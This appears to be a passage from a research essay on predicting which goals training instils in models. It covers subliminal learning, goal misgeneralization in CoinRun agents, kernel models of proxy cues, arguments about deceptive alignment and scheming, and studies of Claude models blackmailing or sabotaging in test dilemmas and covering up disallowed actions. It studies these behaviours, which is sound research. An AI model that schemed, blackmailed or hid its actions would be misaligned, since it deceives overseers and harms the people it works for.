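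Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which a penalty for departing from the original model kept emergent misalignment narrow, but similar penalties strengthened subliminal learning in their experiments. A developer therefore cannot assume that a common precaution against one unintended behaviour will limit another. Such penalties also tend to keep fine-tuning closer to its linear approximation, so subliminal learning may be a nearly linear effect that overfitting hides. The experiments do not establish this, because the lowest ranks also needed the largest learning rates.

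### Which traits transfer, and to which models

Blank and colleagues can partly forecast which preferences a student will acquire. For each of 16 animals, they measured the average change in activations that the teacher's instruction caused. They then added this change to the original model's activations and counted how often the model named the animal. Students tended to acquire preferences for the animals with the strongest effects (rank correlation 0.75). Four animals showed no effect, and none of those preferences transferred. This method requires no fine-tuning of a student, but it requires knowing the teacher's hidden instruction, so a developer who has only the number lists would not know which animal to test. In Tang and colleagues' smaller models, the same kind of measure added no detectable information beyond the strength of the teacher's own preference.

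A student can also acquire a preference that most tests would miss. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves. During training they used Qwen's default instruction, which begins by identifying the model as Qwen. At rank 32, the student named the wolf in 50 per cent of its answers with that instruction and 13 per cent without it. The first-order formula allows for this difference because each prompt has its own gradients, but anyone making a forecast has to specify the whole prompt, including the parts that users never see.

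The theorem requires teacher and student to start from the same weights. Tang and colleagues tested this requirement by pairing versions of one small model that differed in their initial random weights, in the order of their pretraining data, or in both. They trained many students with different settings and counted those whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student:

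| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Only the first row meets the theorem's condition, and transfer there is by far the strongest. But transfer also occurs in the other rows, so some of it must have another cause.

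Part of the cause may be how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then trained students on lists of numbers drawn at random with those frequencies, independently of the prompt and of one another. In the small models, these lists produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original transfer between copies of the same model, but in larger models from another family they produced only 5 to 36 per cent. A signal this simple might carry over between models that have different weights but learned similar associations in pretraining.

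## What does this imply for anticipating learned goals?

A model's goals are harder to predict than its answers because several goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training and different behaviour in situations that training left out. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes the general problem that an agent trained in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may learn the wrong one. The linear theory can still indicate which of two candidate goals a model will follow in a new situation, but only after someone has named the candidates and measured how strongly the model represents each.

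### Agents that learned the wrong goal

The best-studied cases come from video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a game that rewards the player only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it at random, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralization, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. A better reward function would not have helped, because the original already rewarded only reaching the coin.

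A success rate can suggest that an agent has partly learned the right goal when it has not. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end collected 59 per cent of randomly placed coins, but a baseline agent collected 55.5 per cent. Nearly all of the first agent's successes could therefore have been coins that lay in its way.

Agents trained on other games learned other proxies. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Another agent earned rewards by opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with plenty of keys, it collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although it needed only half of them.

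Different parts of an agent may learn different proxies. The CoinRun agents had an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

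Langosco and colleagues also propose a rule for deciding when actions amount to pursuing a goal. They compare how probable the observed actions are under a range of goal-seeking agents and under a range of arbitrary policies. If the actions are more probable under the goal-seeking agents and the reward is low, they count the behaviour as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, this rule gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a policy that got stuck. The kernel formula includes no such rule, but in principle one could apply this one to actions forecast from a kernel. However, it requires a prior over possible goals, and the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

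### Two cues that always agree

A model with two weights shows how the linear theory settles an ambiguity between goals. Let c be an intended cue and p a proxy cue, each +1 or −1. In CoinRun, c might give the direction of the coin and p the direction of the end of the level. The model's output is

f = θ₁ · 1 · c + θ₂ · 3 · p

where 1 and 3 are the strengths with which the starting network represents the two cues. Its tangent kernel is

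K = 1² cc′ + 3² pp′

Both cues equal the label on every training example. If the weights start at zero, each example pushes them in the direction (1, 3), and training stops when θ₁ + 3θ₂ = 1. The weights therefore end at 0.1 and 0.3, so the intended cue supplies 10 per cent of the output and the proxy supplies 90 per cent (3 × 0.3).

When the cues conflict, with c = +1 and p = −1, the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so it follows the proxy. With the strengths swapped, the output is +0.8 and follows the intended cue. The training data, labels and final loss are the same in both cases. A cue's influence depends on the square of its strength, so a threefold difference in strength becomes a ninefold difference in influence.

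Experiments on image classifiers and synthetic data show a similar bias. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how reliably a cue indicates the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. They trained a ResNet on images of a circle and a square, where each shape's colour partly predicted the label. The network relied too heavily on the larger shape's colour, even when it was the less reliable cue. In networks trained on synthetic data, the bias grew with depth.

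Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear models, and they prove that a linear network is unbiased by their measure. Both results are compatible with the two-cue example. The cues in their experiments sometimes disagreed, so the data contained information about which one to trust. Their theorem measures bias by how much rescaling a cue changes the pattern of predictions on data like the training data, and in a linear network rescaling changes only the size of those predictions. For networks with a standard nonlinearity, they prove that the more available of two equally reliable cues has more influence. The proof uses an approximate infinite-width kernel, and the difference first appears in a ninth derivative, so the proof is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

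Strength can also come from the make-up of the training data. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study linear networks trained on clusters of examples. If the clusters' average inputs are perpendicular and have length 1, the final weight on a cluster's direction has size

π / (s + π)

where π is the cluster's share of the data and s is the average variance within clusters. With s = 0.1, a cluster with 90 per cent of the data gets a weight of 0.9 and one with 10 per cent gets 0.5. With s = 0.001, both weights are about 0.99 or higher, so the imbalance outlasts training only when examples within a cluster vary. This formula describes the best linear fit to the data and does not require lazy training. In experiments with a ResNet-18, shortcut labels matched the kernel's leading eigenfunctions better than the correct labels did.

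### What a few conflicting examples change

The simplest remedy for an ambiguous training set is to add examples in which the cues conflict. In the two-cue model, suppose that 2 per cent of the examples have conflicting cues, with labels that follow the intended one. The only perfect fit now ignores the proxy, but training takes a long time to get there:

| Time | Output when cues agree | Output when cues conflict | Same, without the added examples |
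|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.74 |
| 1 | 0.97 | −0.66 | −0.80 |
| 8.1 | 0.98 | 0.00 | −0.80 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.79 | −0.80 |

The kernel's two eigenvalues, averaged over the data, are 9.93 and 0.071. Training in the direction of the larger eigenvalue fits the many ordinary examples, but only training in the direction of the smaller one separates the cues. The model therefore follows the proxy until training has run about 30 times as long as it takes to fit 90 per cent of the ordinary target. A developer who stopped when the average loss was low would deploy a model with the wrong preference, even though the data were enough to identify the right one.

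Langosco and colleagues found that randomizing the coin's position in 2 per cent of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to learn to find coins anywhere. A maze agent needed more variety, and kept using location as a proxy until its target had appeared across quite a large region.

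Diversity has to be of the right kind, though. The original CoinRun levels varied in layout and difficulty, but the coin was always at the end of the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests ways of choosing training levels and scores each agent on both the proxy and the true goal. Agents that failed at the true goal still did well on the proxy, which confirms that they had kept their skills. This check works only if someone has thought of the proxy.

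### How feature learning changes the outcome

The 10 and 90 per cent shares assume a fixed kernel. In the rich regime, the stronger cue can take over almost completely. If the diagonal network from earlier is trained on the same two cues from initial weights of 0.01, the intended cue ends with only 0.15 per cent of the output, and the output under conflict is almost −1. Even with strengths of 1 and 1.1, the intended cue's share is 29 per cent in this network, compared with 45 per cent in the linear model. In both cases, the linear model correctly predicts which cue has the larger share but underestimates its lead.

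A kernel computed at the random starting weights can also wrongly predict which cue will dominate, because earlier training changes the cues' strengths. If pretraining includes many tasks in which the intended cue is useful, it might raise that cue's strength from 1 to 6 while the proxy stays at 3. The intended cue would then supply 36/45, or 80 per cent, of the output after fine-tuning, and the output when the cues conflict would be +0.6. The kernel would have predicted −0.8.

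For a language model, the strengths therefore have to come from the empirical tangent kernel after pretraining. One could write prompts on which two candidate goals would lead to different answers, then use the kernel to calculate how training on the planned data would move the model between those answers. Anguita and colleagues' results imply that behavioural tests before fine-tuning cannot replace this calculation. Even with the right kernel, the forecast covers only the prompts and goals chosen for the comparison.

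### Does training favour hidden goals?

More varied training cannot separate every pair of goals. A model might behave well in training because it expects good behaviour to help it achieve some other goal later, which is called deceptive alignment or scheming. Such a model would give the intended answer in every situation it recognized as training, including those designed to expose simple proxies. Hubinger (2022) argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that this is the default outcome of machine learning under two different assumptions about how training works.

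The first assumption is low path dependence, which means that similar training runs all end at essentially the same simple solution. A model with the intended goal must encode that goal, which may be complicated. A scheming model can have any long-term goal, however simple, and use its knowledge of the world to work out what training rewards. There are also far more such goals, which suggests that training is more likely to produce one of them. Hubinger accepts that scheming has a disadvantage, because the model has to do extra reasoning before each answer.

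Under high path dependence, the order in which a model learns things affects the goals it ends up with. Early in training, it picks up rough proxies for the intended goal. If it understands the training process before those proxies become accurate, turning a proxy into a long-term goal quickly improves its performance, because the model then has a reason to do whatever training rewards. After that, gradient descent puts little pressure on the goal to change. According to Hubinger, this path is shorter than the one to a model with the intended goal.

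Counting goals is the weakest part of the case that scheming is likely. For 1,000 yes-or-no questions outside the training set, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of answers, and nearly all of them are about half wrong. A large enough network could fit its training data and produce any of these lists. If we treated them as equally likely, we would expect trained networks to perform at chance on new questions, which they do not. A count of goals is informative only if we weight each goal by the probability that training produces it, and in the two-cue model that probability depends on the strengths of the features. The number of possible hidden goals is therefore not good evidence that scheming is likely, though this objection does not show that it is unlikely.

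The argument from simplicity depends on what "simple" means. Hubinger means the length of the instructions needed to specify an algorithm in the weights. In kernel theory, a network most easily learns functions with large eigenvalues, which at random starting weights are often smooth or low-degree functions of the input. Results about one kind of simplicity do not automatically apply to the other. Pretraining also complicates the comparison, because a capable model needs detailed concepts of honesty and human wishes whether or not it schemes. A simpler goal may therefore make a scheming model only slightly simpler overall.

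The step-by-step account can express part of the argument about paths. Let s be the model's awareness of its training and g be how far its goals extend beyond the current task, and suppose that scheming adds s · g to performance. The gradient of this term is s with respect to g and g with respect to s. If both start at zero, the term doesn't push either one and adds nothing to the starting kernel, just as a network can't pick up the later terms of a staircase function until it has learned the earlier ones. If pretraining has already raised s to 1, the term pushes g up from the first step.

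A kernel computed before a model understands its own training would therefore not help us predict this route to scheming, but one computed afterwards might. The example also depends on performance improving a little each time the model's goals become slightly longer-term. If slightly longer-term goals bring no benefit until the model is a fully competent schemer, gradient descent would not favour them. Before the model understands its training, long-term goals may even lower its reward by leading it to give up something now for a later gain, and training would then weaken them.

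### Are trained networks like random samples?

Part of the evidence for low path dependence comes from Mingard and colleagues, whose work Hubinger summarizes. They compare training a network to fit the data by gradient descent with repeatedly drawing random weights and keeping only the networks that fit. The second method amounts to sampling from a Bayesian posterior. A given solution has a fairly similar probability under both methods, so the distribution of random starting weights seems to explain most of why training finds some solutions more often than others.

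In the two-cue model, gradient descent matches Bayesian sampling exactly, but different runs reach different solutions. Both weights start as random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Gradient descent corrects the combination θ₁ + 3θ₂ and leaves the perpendicular combination at its random starting value. The trained weights then have the same distribution as random weights that fit the training data. When the cues conflict, the output averages −0.8 with a standard deviation of 1.9, so it follows the intended cue in 34 per cent of runs. With a starting standard deviation of 0.1, it almost never does. A network can therefore be a perfect Bayesian sampler while its behaviour in new situations depends heavily on the random seed.

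Grokking, which Hubinger also cites, has a similar weakness as evidence. Modular addition has one correct answer for every input, so runs that all reach it do not show what happens when several solutions fit. As contrary evidence, Hubinger cites copies of the language model BERT that sometimes generalized very differently after fine-tuning on the same data.

The Bayesian argument depends more on infinite-width results than the others do. Random weights almost never fit a real dataset, so the probability of a solution under random sampling is hard to measure directly. One can calculate it in the infinite-width limit, where random networks follow a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel. But that limit leaves out feature learning, and the parity and staircase results show how much feature learning can change which solution a network finds. The limit also describes weights drawn from scratch,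 whereas a fine-tuned model starts from pretrained weights, so the relevant comparison would be with random changes to those weights. Hubinger's arguments about simplicity and paths do not assume infinite width, but no theorem supports them.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use a Bayesian theory that works at finite width, called singular learning theory. They compare a simple but misaligned solution with a complex but aligned one. If the simple solution has an extra loss of Δ per example and its complexity is lower by Λ, the log-odds in its favour after n examples are approximately

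Λ log n − Δn

With Λ = 50 and Δ = 0.01, the simple solution has the higher posterior probability until n reaches about 54,500. Data that clearly favour the aligned solution can therefore fail to produce it if there are too few examples. If the two solutions fit equally well, as in the scheming case, Δ is zero and more data of the same kind further favour the simpler one.

It is less certain that gradient descent follows this pattern. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that it does not necessarily find the weights that the posterior favours. In one experiment they cite, transformers did approach a simpler solution first and a more complex one later. But the simpler solution generalized while the complex one memorized its data, so a preference for simplicity can favour the solution that developers want.

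### Does fine-tuning select dispositions or build them?

A pretrained language model has learned to imitate many kinds of author, so fine-tuning may mostly select among dispositions it already has. One can model this without a tangent kernel by tracking the share of answers that come from each disposition. Suppose 6 per cent of a model's answers come from the intended disposition and 3 per cent from a proxy, and that all of these answers receive a reward of 1 while the other 91 per cent receive 0.

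If training multiplies each share by a factor that depends only on its reward, the intended disposition and the proxy stay at a ratio of 2 to 1, and the model ends at about 67 and 33 per cent. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with a separate score for each disposition, instead strengthens common successful behaviour faster than rare successful behaviour, because the model samples it more often. By the time the unrewarded answers have fallen to 1 per cent, the intended disposition accounts for 96 per cent and the proxy for 3 per cent. If the proxy had started with the 2 to 1 lead, it would have reached 96 per cent. The reward is identical in both cases, so the outcome depends on the shares each disposition had after pretraining.

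Nadaf's experiments are evidence for selection, since the directions that controlled misalignment existed before fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues' results are also consistent with selection, because the same insecure code had opposite effects on different pretraining checkpoints.

Reinforcement learning can also create behaviour that the starting model almost never shows. The CoinRun agents acquired both their skills and their proxies through reinforcement learning. Among language models, examples include the programming skill that appeared suddenly in Sun and colleagues' experiment and the cheating that appeared late in the training of Beigi and colleagues' coding model. As such training continues, more of its data comes from behaviour that earlier training produced, and the original shares may have less effect on the result. But the language-model examples are skills and exploits, so they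 do not establish that long reinforcement learning gives a language model a new goal that it pursues across situations.

The most detailed evidence from a working developer favours selection. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged research in fictional dilemmas. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, rather than later training that rewarded such behaviour. The safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, so in dilemmas where the model acted on its own with tools, it fell back on the behaviour of AI characters in its pretraining text. Misbehaviour was more common when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so the effect of the safety training apparently depended partly on the name.

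Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar dilemmas, which lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The two-cue model may explain the difference. An example that only shows the right action fits both "act ethically" and "avoid the bait in this kind of story", but a model that represents the ethical considerations can predict the written reasons much more easily than one that does not. This is an interpretation, since the study did not measure a kernel.

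Kutasov and colleagues found that training worked better when it looked less like the test. They trained the model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own, and reached a rate of about 1 per cent on the test with 3 million tokens. Training directly on dilemmas resembling the test took about 85 million tokens to reach the same rate. The advice training also improved scores on a broader automated assessment, while the direct training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. A developer could not have distinguished these two outcomes using the original test alone.

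Training the model to predict better behaviour from AI characters also helped. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent after training on a large set of documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs that behave well. The stories did not involve blackmail or similar tests. This supports the view that behaviour in new situations draws on dispositions from pretraining. But it also makes selecting dispositions harder to distinguish from building them, because the documents changed the dispositions from which later training could select.

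In these experiments the improvements lasted through subsequent reinforcement learning, and alignment kept improving during it. This is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning was producing the bad behaviour in those models, but it is weaker evidence about longer training on other tasks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark left out of the search, in audits with longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic notes that the project did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

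Anthropic's researchers do not regard the problem as solved. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. One reason he gives for studying a model's internal workings is to anticipate how training will shape its alignment. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so it is harder to tell from their answers alone which of several goals they are following.
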